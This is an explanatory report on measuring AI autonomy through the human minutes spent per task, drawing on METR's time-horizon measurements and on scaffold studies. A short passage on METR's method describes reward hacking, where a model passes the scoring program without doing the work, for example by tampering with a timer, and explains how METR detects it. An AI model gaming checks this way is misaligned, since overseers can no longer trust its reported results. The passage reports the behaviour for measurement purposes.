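# Falling human input per task as a leading indicator of AI autonomy

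## What counts as human input to an AI task

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. It reads files, runs programs, takes in the results and continues until it reaches the goal or stops. People contribute to nearly every task they give an agent by writing instructions, answering questions, and checking and correcting the output. The human input to a task is the time this work takes, from the first instruction to the last correction. A full count also includes a share of the labour spent training the model and building the software around it.

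If the same work needs less human input each year, the decline might predict how much AI systems will soon be able to do without help. Economists call a measure that does this a leading indicator. Whether human input is one depends on what counts as input and why the amount falls.

### One task and the people who work on it

Suppose a developer on a small team that runs an online shop asks a coding agent to let customers download their past orders as a spreadsheet. A skilled developer would need about four hours to build this without AI, so the task's human-equivalent time is about 240 minutes. This figure measures the size of the task and doesn't depend on how long the agent runs, which may be ten minutes or two hours.

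The first human input is the instructions, such as which orders and columns to include and how to handle refunds. This stage can take more work than the word "prompt" suggests. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work. Some drafted and debated a plan with the agent before any code was written. Some split a big task into pieces small enough to test one by one. One developer, when the agent kept getting the task wrong, wrote the central lines by hand and left the rest to the agent.

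The agent also needs a scaffold, which is the software and standing instructions that give a model its tools, memory and working loop. Much of the scaffold comes with the product, but teams add to it. One interviewee called a file of base instructions for the agent "the most important asset" and described constantly maintaining it. Another kept a list of things the agent must never delete. This work also serves every later task, so only part of it counts as human input to the spreadsheet task.

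An intervention is any human action during a task that corrects, redirects or unblocks the agent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitoring, which is watching whether a system meets some standard, from intervening, which is acting when monitoring reveals a problem. A person can watch for twenty minutes without intervening, so a count of interventions misses that time, which should be counted as review. Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched the agent. One found that redirecting it midway did not work, and that the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

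Then the developer reviews the finished code: reads the changes, runs the tests, downloads a spreadsheet and opens it. If the refunds are wrong, someone has to repair them, by hand or by sending the agent back. In practice review and repair run together. Dhanorkar and colleagues heard that each fix by the agent calls for another full review, because the agent may have changed other things along the way. (Twelve of the 17 worked at one large technology company, and the interviews date from July and August 2025, so the habits may have moved on with the models.)

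Long before a task is requested, people write examples, grade answers and set practice problems for the model's training. This work is also human input, but it is spread over all the tasks the model will ever do.

### Adding it up

Put together, the parts make a sum, with every term in human minutes:

H = instructions + (scaffold labour ÷ tasks served) + (interventions × minutes each) + review + (chance of failure × repair time) + a share of training labour

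This breakdown is an accounting device, not an established metric. It keeps the parts separate because one can rise while another falls. For the spreadsheet task, the total is 71 minutes, using invented but plausible numbers and leaving out training labour.

| Part | How the minutes arise | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | One brief and a short plan | 10 |
| Scaffold labour | 600 minutes of set-up, spread over 100 tasks | 6 |
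| Interventions | 3 interventions of 4 minutes | 12 |
| Review | Reading the changes and testing them | 25 |
| Repair | A 30% chance of 60 minutes' work | 18 |
| Total | | 71 |

Dividing by the size of the task gives 71 ÷ 240, or about 0.30 human minutes per human-equivalent minute.

The example also shows how much the ratio depends on how human time is counted. If the team uses its scaffold for 20 tasks and then throws it away, the scaffold term rises from 6 minutes to 30 and the ratio to 0.40, with the same model. With the scaffold term at its original 6 minutes, a much better model that failed one time in ten would save 12 minutes of expected repair and lower the ratio to 0.25. A perfect model, needing no interventions or repair, would still leave 41 minutes of human time, a ratio of 0.17, if people still wrote the same instructions and read every line.

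Other researchers use similar sums. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, adds up specification, verification, correction and decomposition (splitting a task into pieces an agent can handle). OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), which compares models with professionals on real work products, combines the time an expert needs to review an output with the chance that the output falls short, and assumes that the expert then does the whole task from scratch. On that assumption, a failure in the spreadsheet example adds 240 minutes of human work instead of 60, and the ratio rises to 0.52. The ratio therefore depends heavily on whether people fix bad work or start over, which varies by trade.

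The sum in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) is the closest to the one above, with the worker specifying, waiting, checking and then repairing, but it differs in two ways. It counts waiting as worker time, while the sum above leaves waiting out on the assumption that the developer does something else in the meantime. The more serious difference is that the worker in Lijo's sum repairs only the defects found in checking, which leaves the rest for someone else to deal with later.

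Lijo gives the example of two analysts who use the same model to write a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other accepts the draft because it looks good and finishes in six. Their ratios of time spent to manual time are 0.38 and 0.07, so the second case seems to show much greater AI autonomy, even though the model made the same two errors in both. Human input therefore has to include the time spent on all later corrections, whoever makes them, and anyone who reports a fall in it also needs to report how many errors got through. Few sources of usage data can track work through to its last correction.

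### Why divide by the size of the task

People who get better agents tend to give them bigger jobs. Suppose that a year later the same team hands over a task of 1,200 human-equivalent minutes and spends 180 minutes on it. Human input per task has grown 2.5 times, but the ratio of human input to task size has halved, from 0.30 to 0.15. Anyone who tracked only minutes per task would wrongly conclude that the agent had become less autonomous.

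Liang's model gives a reason to expect this pattern. It treats a task as a series of decisions, a fixed fraction of which are "novel", meaning that the agent cannot guess what the person wants. The person spends some effort specifying each novel decision and a little verifying every decision, so total human effort is proportional to the size of the task. A better agent lowers the ratio of human effort to task size, but effort still grows linearly. In Liang's simulations of tasks with 30% novel decisions, a more accurate agent that also caught most of its own errors cut human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36 units.

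Liang acknowledges that the proportionality is an assumption, and it can fail. Automated tests can make checking a large program take nearly the same effort as checking a small one. One high-level instruction can settle hundreds of small decisions. An agent that learns during a task needs less help towards the end. If human effort grows more slowly than task size, the ratio falls when people choose longer tasks, even if the model hasn't changed. Statisticians call this a mix shift, where an average moves because the things in it have changed. A fair comparison over time holds the size and kind of task roughly fixed.

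The denominator is also unreliable, because somebody has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a developer's report on its own system, asked participants to estimate this for their part of each task. They rated 33% of the tasks as infeasible without AI, so those tasks have no human-equivalent time to divide by. The report also tracks a cruder ratio, agent actions per human prompt, in a fixed group of 22 people. Keeping the group fixed guards against one kind of mix shift. But a prompt may take ten seconds or half an hour to write, and the ratio also rises when an agent takes more steps to do the same thing.

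### What a model can do alone and what people let it do

Human input can fall because the model needs less help or because people decide to give less. A model's potential autonomy is what it can finish without human help when allowed to try, while the autonomy users grant it is how far they let it work without approving, steering or checking what it does.

Several published schemes define what counts as human input. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) lists six levels of autonomy: no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and fully autonomous agent. In its account, rising capability "unlocks" the higher levels but does not determine which level people use. People may sensibly stay at a low level for safety, teaching or pleasure. For example, someone may still want to drive a car that can drive itself.

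*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines each level by the role of the user rather than the AI. At level 1, the user is an operator who plans the work and calls on the agent when needed. At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the planning and the work and can take over at any moment. At level 3, the user is a consultant whom the agent asks for advice and preferences. (In the previous scheme, the consultant is the AI.) At level 4, the user is an approver who deals only with blockers and consequential actions, and at level 5, an observer who can switch the agent off. To show that autonomy is a design decision, the paper describes how a developer could build one agent at all five levels, using the same model, tools and request, which is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI.

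In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) give each agent two grades, one for what it can do and one for what the company allows. The capability grade sets a ceiling on the permission grade. They compare this with an employee who is fully able to do a job but must still ask for approval. They place advanced coding agents at the fourth of five capability levels but expect most real applications to run at the first three permission levels, where a person carries out, decides or supervises the work.

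Researchers can read part of the autonomy granted to an agent from its software. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scored orchestration code, the program that routes messages between models, tools and people, without running any agent. The study used AutoGen, an open-source framework in which every agent has a setting for human input. With "always", the agent asks a person after each step; with "terminate", it carries on until it gets the command to stop; with "never", it does not wait for anyone. The study also graded what actions the agent can take, whether it runs in a protected environment, how freely agents call one another, and what a user can see. Three researchers scored ten applications, and seven of these got the highest autonomy grade for human input.

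The method is cheap and safe, and the raters agreed fairly well overall (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), though only weakly on which actions an agent could take (0.30). It is an incomplete measure of human input because code shows where a person may or must step in, but not how often anyone does or for how long. Cihon and colleagues themselves ask whether an agent that seeks approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click, which can't be determined from the setting alone.

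Feng and colleagues object to code inspection on similar grounds and propose an "assisted evaluation". The tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no user involved. If the agent falls short of a chosen success rate, the tester runs it again with a user who only approves or rejects, then with one who also gives advice, and so on with increasing involvement. The result is the least human help the agent needs to reach the threshold. This comes close to measuring human input for forecasting, because it holds quality fixed and doesn't depend on how much the user trusts the agent. It also identifies agents that fail alone but succeed after one click of approval, which a pass-or-fail test of full autonomy would fail even though they are nearly autonomous for most practical purposes.

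In ordinary use, how much autonomy an agent exercises depends partly on how much its users trust it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of the company's own usage logs, describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. Part of the evidence is that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work by its coding agent grew smoothly over several months. If capability alone had driven the growth, they would have jumped with each new model. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the user base, the product and the ambition of the tasks were also changing. The lengths of these stretches are not comparable to the nearly five-hour tasks that the testing organisation METR credited to one Claude model, because METR measures how long a task takes a human, while Anthropic's logs record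 how long the agent ran.

### What a leading indicator has to do

The term "leading indicator" comes from the study of business cycles. In the mid-1930s, economists at the US National Bureau of Economic Research began to sort economic series by when they change direction. The Conference Board (2022), which publishes a leading index for the United States, says that leading indicators tend to change direction before the cycle does, while coincident indicators, such as employment and production, define the cycle itself. It adds that a leading index sometimes gives a false signal.

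*OECD System of Composite Leading Indicators* (Gyomai and Guidetti, 2012) sets out the tests that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, applies to candidate leading indicators. Each candidate needs a reference series to predict, which for the OECD is gross domestic product. The candidate should turn, meaning reach a peak or trough, an average of six to nine months before the reference does, and this lead should not vary much. A series that turns within two months of the reference, before or after, counts as coincident. The candidate should not miss cycles or signal extra ones. There must also be an economic reason for the lead, not just a past correlation. For example, new orders come before production because factories make things after customers order them.

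For AI, the reference series is autonomous capability, such as the length of task that models finish without help. Human input per human-equivalent minute would have to fall before that capability appears, with a lead long enough to act on and consistent enough to rely on. It would also have to fall because models need less help to reach the same quality. A fall caused by skipped checks or easier tasks would be a false signal. The expected pattern is that help on tasks of a given size shrinks until models do them alone. The indicator would miss a new model that suddenly does alone what its predecessor could do only with constant help. Such a jump is possible in Liang's model, where human effort stays proportional to the task until every one of its components reaches zero, and then drops all at once. Liang also calls this the prediction most likely to be wrong.

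Testing whether one series leads another is harder for AI than for economies. Gyomai and Guidetti remove the long-term trend from each series before comparing turning points, because two series with trends will appear to move together whether or not they are related. Business cycles have many turning points, but AI capability has mostly risen, so removing the trend leaves little to compare.

The deployment overhang is another reason to doubt that human input is a leading indicator. If people supervise a model less closely only after it has shown for months that it can do the work, then human input in everyday use lags capability. It might still predict how far people will let AI work alone in the wider economy, but that is different from predicting capability. Assisted evaluations would avoid this problem because the user helps only as much as the agent needs. However, they are expensive,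 requiring up to five runs of every task by Feng and colleagues' count, while usage logs are generated by ordinary use.

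## How long a task models can finish with no help

Testing whether changes in human input precede changes in autonomous capability requires a measure of that capability. The most widely used is the time horizon, which METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced in 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that METR predicts the model will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR gives the model no human help during the tasks and varies their length.

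### From a set of tasks to a curve

METR's Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The longest take a person about 30 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each task must be self-contained and well specified, with a result that a program can check. It must also be a single piece of work. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could divide the problems among themselves. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

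METR then times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models, and asks them to finish as fast as they can. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, that a typical task gets about four attempts. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. For times of 2, 4 and 16 hours, the geometric mean is about 5 hours, while the ordinary average is more than 7. METR has no valid timing for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, and uses an expert's estimate instead.

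METR then connects the model to a scaffold and starts six independent runs of each task, with limits on running time and on how much text the model can process. A scoring program marks each run as a success or a failure.

Some of those successes are false, because a model can satisfy the scoring program without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to speed up a program might tamper with the timer. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. When it prepared Time Horizon 1.1, METR also revised or removed tasks that were easy to cheat on. Missed cheating would matter most on the longest tasks, because there are so few of them that a handful of false successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably.

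Finally, METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to each model's results to estimate its chance of success at any task length. METR groups similar tasks into families and gives each task in a large family less weight, so that 20 variants of one exercise don't count as 20 separate pieces of evidence.

### The formula and an example

The curve has two parameters, and with the horizon as one of them it reads:

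P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (log2 h50 − log2 t)))

Here P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. The 50% horizon, h50, is the task length at which the bracket is zero and P(t) is one half. The slope b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the logarithm is base 2, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by exp(b).

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. The first figure is roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which Cotra (2026), writing from inside METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The second is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Going from 1.5 hours to 12 hours takes three doublings, so b is 1.386 ÷ 3, or about 0.46. Together, b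 and the 50% horizon determine the rest of the curve.

| Success rate | Odds of success | Doublings below 12 hours | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 12 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 3 | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 4.8 | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 6.4 | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 9.9 | 44 seconds |

The last row is calculated, not measured. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, including very short ones, which are hard to design and to time people on. The results would also depend more on choices in the analysis and on broken tasks. If one task in a hundred has a faulty scoring program, a perfect model will appear to succeed 99% of the time. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), made the same point about success rates of 95% and 98%.

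A two-parameter curve also can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) explains that a model's 80% horizon can fall when it gets better at very hard tasks, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model that was the best in the 2025 data, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). These figures give a slope of 0.70 and a 99% horizon of about 38 seconds. By this calculation, a newer model with twelve times the 50% horizon would be hardly any better at the 99% level. The small difference is more likely a product of the curve's shape than a fact about the models.

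METR expects the true horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as those at 50% and 80%, which had doubling times of 212 and 213 days in the 2025 data. But the 50% and 80% horizons come from the same fitted curves, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. High reliability matters a great deal for human input because people can stop checking an agent's work only on tasks where failures are rare or do little harm, and METR's data provide little evidence about how long those tasks can be.

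### Reading a twelve-hour horizon

Horizons are measured by how long tasks take people, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can run by itself for 12 hours, as people often assume. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person would write in several attempts. A model could therefore finish a 12-hour task in two hours. It could also run for 12 hours and fail at a task that a person would finish quickly.

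A model that succeeds on 50% of tasks of a given length may complete some of them every time and fail others every time. METR found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the data. If repeated runs were independent, all of a model's runs on a given task should have had the same result in about 60% of cases, but they did in 83%. Trying again therefore often won't help. A team that learns which jobs its agent always gets right could stop supervising those, even if the agent's average on jobs of that size is poor.

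The spreadsheet task from the first section would take a skilled developer four hours. On this curve, the model in the worked example would complete a task of that length 68% of the time. The 32% chance of failure is close to the 30% assumed in the earlier sum, and at 60 minutes per repair it adds about 19 minutes of expected human work. If the horizon doubled three times, to 96 hours, and the slope stayed the same, the chance of failure would fall to 11% and the expected repair work to about 6 minutes. An eightfold increase in the horizon would therefore save about 13 of the roughly 71 minutes of human work. The 53 minutes for instructions, scaffold, interventions and review would stay the same unless the agent also needed less steering or people changed how they worked with it.

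Even this estimate is generous to the model, because METR times people who are new to the task, and they need longer than someone who already knows the code. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. If the shop's developer would need four hours, an outsider might need eight, and eight is the better figure to put into the formula.

METR's tasks are also tidy. It rates them on 16 kinds of "messiness", and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a mean score of 3.2, with no task above 8. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's 2025 paper, and their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders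 of magnitude. The figures below therefore describe one kind of work, in which the goal is clear at the start and a program can check the result.

### The series from 2025 to late 2026

The 2025 paper covered models released since 2019 and found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months. That figure is still widely quoted, but it's now mainly of historical interest because growth has been faster in recent years.

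Time Horizon 1.1 followed in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, updated 53 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Estimates mostly rose for newer models and fell for older ones, which made recent growth look faster.

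| Models counted | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The first row is the same in both versions partly because METR didn't retest the models from before 2023 and carried their old estimates over.)

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things. They also aren't independent checks on each other, because 155 tasks and 1,707 runs appear in both, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026).

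The next problem was that models began to pass nearly every task. Measuring a 12-hour horizon requires many tasks of about that length, including some that the model fails. METR (2026) said in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6 came out the same month. According to Cotra, the set included 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. METR's 95% confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the estimate "extremely noisy" (quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI).

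Because recent models failed so few of the tasks, small decisions in the analysis began to affect the estimates. In March, METR (2026) reported that it had corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a statistical adjustment that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. The correction shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

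In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved. But it still occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

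METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon of the best models now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Citing the news site The Information, it adds that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

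A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is about half the original seven months, but it lies between the two recent figures from Time Horizon 1.1, 131 and 89 days. The update therefore suggests that the fast growth since 2023 has continued on longer tasks, but it is not evidence that growth has accelerated further.

Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of these tasks, including one in which models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had been moving towards such tests for some time. In September, one of the five tasks METR (2026) used to examine Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was based on a collection of conceptual arguments with ratings.

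In the other task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR described newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The same article reports that METR employees considered none of the designs useful. Both statements can be true if the bar is a minimum standard that a design can meet without being worth using. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on work that needs judgment, which is harder to reconcile with METR's description.

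These results matter for human input because judgment is part of what people still supply. When a developer decides which features a customer needs, or a researcher decides which result to pursue, no program can score the choice. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain difficult to establish. (OpenAI has reported a similar gap between METR's original tasks and work its own employees assign.)

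### How well the numbers stand up

The human times are the least certain part of the method, especially for the longest tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. The other 26 lengths are estimates. Timing people on those 26 tasks, with four attempts at each and eight hours per attempt, would take at least 832 hours of skilled work.

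In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (late November 2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis, treating the human times as uncertain estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed more. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and taking the failed ones into account made the horizons 28% to 47% longer. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as skilled people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 12-hour horizon could really be about 5 hours or about 28. This error is hypothetical and isn't an estimate of how wrong METR's times are.

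Such an error doesn't change the doubling time because it multiplies every horizon by the same number. An error that grew with task length would change it. For example, if METR found stronger people for its harder tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and METR would be underestimating growth. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI systems by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated from data how difficulty rises with human time, using 228 tasks and 26 models. They found METR's assumption roughly true over most of the range, but not between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises. A model that can do a 3-minute task is therefore close to being able to do a 30-minute one, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder, though both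 are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did, with most of the improvement coming from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

This may explain some of the apparent speed of the recent doublings. METR's estimates for GPT-4 in Time Horizon 1.1 are a little under four minutes, so the growth since 2023 includes the range where a small improvement produces a large increase in the horizon. But Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the scores were almost identical to METR's original estimates. *BRIDGE* (2026) found that a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time accounts for 81% of the variation in difficulty across METR's tasks. The trend in ability therefore looks solid, but the conversion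 into hours is approximate.

Nobody knows whether the relationship holds for tasks of weeks or months. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that it does, since the curve could flatten or steepen again beyond the existing tasks. Cotra has a different worry, that very long tasks may really be collections of shorter ones. A person debugging one failing test has to keep the whole problem in mind, but a month-long project usually breaks down into parts that different people can do. If that were true of all large projects, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size by dividing them up. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring long tasks by the calendar time a team would need, which would give less credit for work that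 is large but easy to divide.

The doubling time depends far more on which years are counted than on errors in the human times. Within Time Horizon 1.1, it is 196 days for models since 2019 and 89 days for models since 2024. A forecaster has to choose which one to extend, and the data may not settle the choice. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another reanalysis of Time Horizon 1.1, fitted four reasonable models of growth that matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. It also argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. For comparisons with human input, it is safest to use only the series' direction and approximate speed since 2023. The series is too imprecise to support a claim that depends on whether some model's horizon was 10 hours or 20.

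### The human work the test leaves out

A METR run has no interventions to count in the first section's sum for human input. This makes the time horizon a suitable reference series, because it changes only when models can do more alone, not when users become more trusting. For the same reason, METR doesn't record near misses, such as an agent that needed only a single hint, which the assisted evaluation of Feng and colleagues would identify. If the help that agents need shrinks gradually before it disappears, METR's scores would miss most of the decline, and a measure of human input might show it earlier.

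People still do a lot of work before and after each run. Someone has to turn a general aim into a self-contained task with clear instructions, and then write a program that recognises a correct result. In ordinary use, the first job is part of giving instructions, and the second replaces much of the review. A shop delegating its spreadsheet feature the way METR does would have to settle every question about refunds and write the tests before the agent began. In Liang's terms, METR's task designers have already made most of the novel decisions, the ones an agent can't guess.

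The setup also takes skilled work. METR staff first use a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold for the new model and fix failures unrelated to its ability. The roughly 1,000 runs that follow should take about a day, but the infrastructure breaks or tasks need repair, and people have to restart runs and review those that look like cheating. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

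The scaffold can affect the result, though usually not by much. With Time Horizon 1.1, METR moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It tested five models on the old tasks using both. The estimate for OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect, while the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Only o3 and GPT-4o had significantly different success rates, and both did better with Vivaria. When METR compared three models on the new tasks, the differences almost disappeared, with o3 at 116 minutes in one system and 119 in the other.

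## The human work of building software and instructions around a model

METR sets up a scaffold of software and instructions around a model before testing it, and any company that wants an agent to work on its code or invoices sets one up too. The human work this takes per task can fall because models need less scaffolding, or because more tasks share one scaffold with no change in the model, as in the first section's example.

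### One pass through the loop

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. A scaffold, which many papers call a harness, runs a loop that turns this text into actions. The agent that adds the spreadsheet download to the online shop is an example of a model working through a scaffold.

The scaffold first assembles a prompt from the developer's request, the standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured the fixed part of the prompt, which the scaffold sends to the model at every step. It is about 16,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Anthropic's Claude Code, 7,000 in the open-source OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold.

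The model replies with a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for an action such as searching the shop's code for the word "refund". The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back, because the model keeps nothing between calls. On later passes, the model opens files, edits them and runs tests.

The conversation may outgrow the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. Claude Code and OpenCode automatically shorten the history before that happens. mini-SWE-agent doesn't, so its run ends if the conversation gets too long. Otherwise, a run stops when the model submits its work or reaches a limit on steps, time or output.

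Mistakes in the software and instructions around a model can look like mistakes by the model. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) scanned 58 recorded failures of one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the scaffold then delivered a final answer that no agent had written.

### From SWE-agent to 100 lines

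SWE-bench provides the clearest record of how much scaffolding coding models need. The benchmark contains 2,294 real problem reports from 12 Python projects, and the agent has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. SWE-agent, an early scaffold by the same team, solved 12.47% of the problems in March 2024. Its developers later recalled that models were then "great at chatting, but not much else", so scaffolds had to be complicated to get useful work out of them.

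In July 2025 the team released mini-SWE-agent. The agent is about 100 lines of Python, plus a little more code to connect it to a model and a computer, and its only tool is the command line. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, it solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of 500 problems. The developers were "pretty stunned" by this result, having spent more than a year on SWE-agent.

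The model and the set of problems changed along with the scaffold, so the rise from 12% to 65% doesn't measure the scaffold's effect alone. The scores below are all for SWE-bench Verified. They come from the developers and from *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design.

| Scaffold | Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with added tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.0% |
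| SWE-agent with added tools | Claude Opus 4 | 73.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% |
| Anthropic's unpublished scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% |

Switching from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 added 24 points when both ran in mini-SWE-agent, while moving Sonnet 4 from mini-SWE-agent to Anthropic's private scaffold added five. Mini-SWE-agent, a minimal agent, has since become a standard testing tool. SWE-bench uses it for the default view of its Verified results, and the research organisation Epoch AI uses scores from it for all the results it reports on the newer DeepSWE benchmark.

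The fuller scaffolds contain procedures that people wrote. Claude Code and OpenCode, for example, have a separate planning stage (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026, *DCAS*). mini-SWE-agent has none, so the model must decide when to explore, plan or try again. When a product includes planning, file editing and memory management, these features now work for almost any programming task. Teams still write the instructions that vendors can't know, such as their house rules and how to reach their own systems.

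The human work on scaffolds per coding task has therefore almost certainly fallen, although the evidence consists of scores and lines of code, not hours worked. Total work may well have grown. Popular scaffolds release new versions more than twice a day, according to Ben Sghaier and colleagues, cited by Liu and Han. With the model held fixed, one scaffold's token use nearly doubled over 35 consecutive releases, with no significant gain in score.

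### Measuring the scaffold gap

A simple measure of how much a model depends on this work is the scaffold gap:

Scaffold gap = score with a specialised scaffold − score with a minimal scaffold

The model and the tasks must be the same in both tests. Suppose elaborate planning instructions once added 20 points and now add none. The model has most likely learned to plan, so people no longer need to write those instructions.

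Effort to bring out a model's abilities used to raise its scores much more. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, cites SWE-bench Verified scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, of 33% with little such effort and 62.2% with a lot. The gap was about 29 points, compared with five for Sonnet 4 in 2025.

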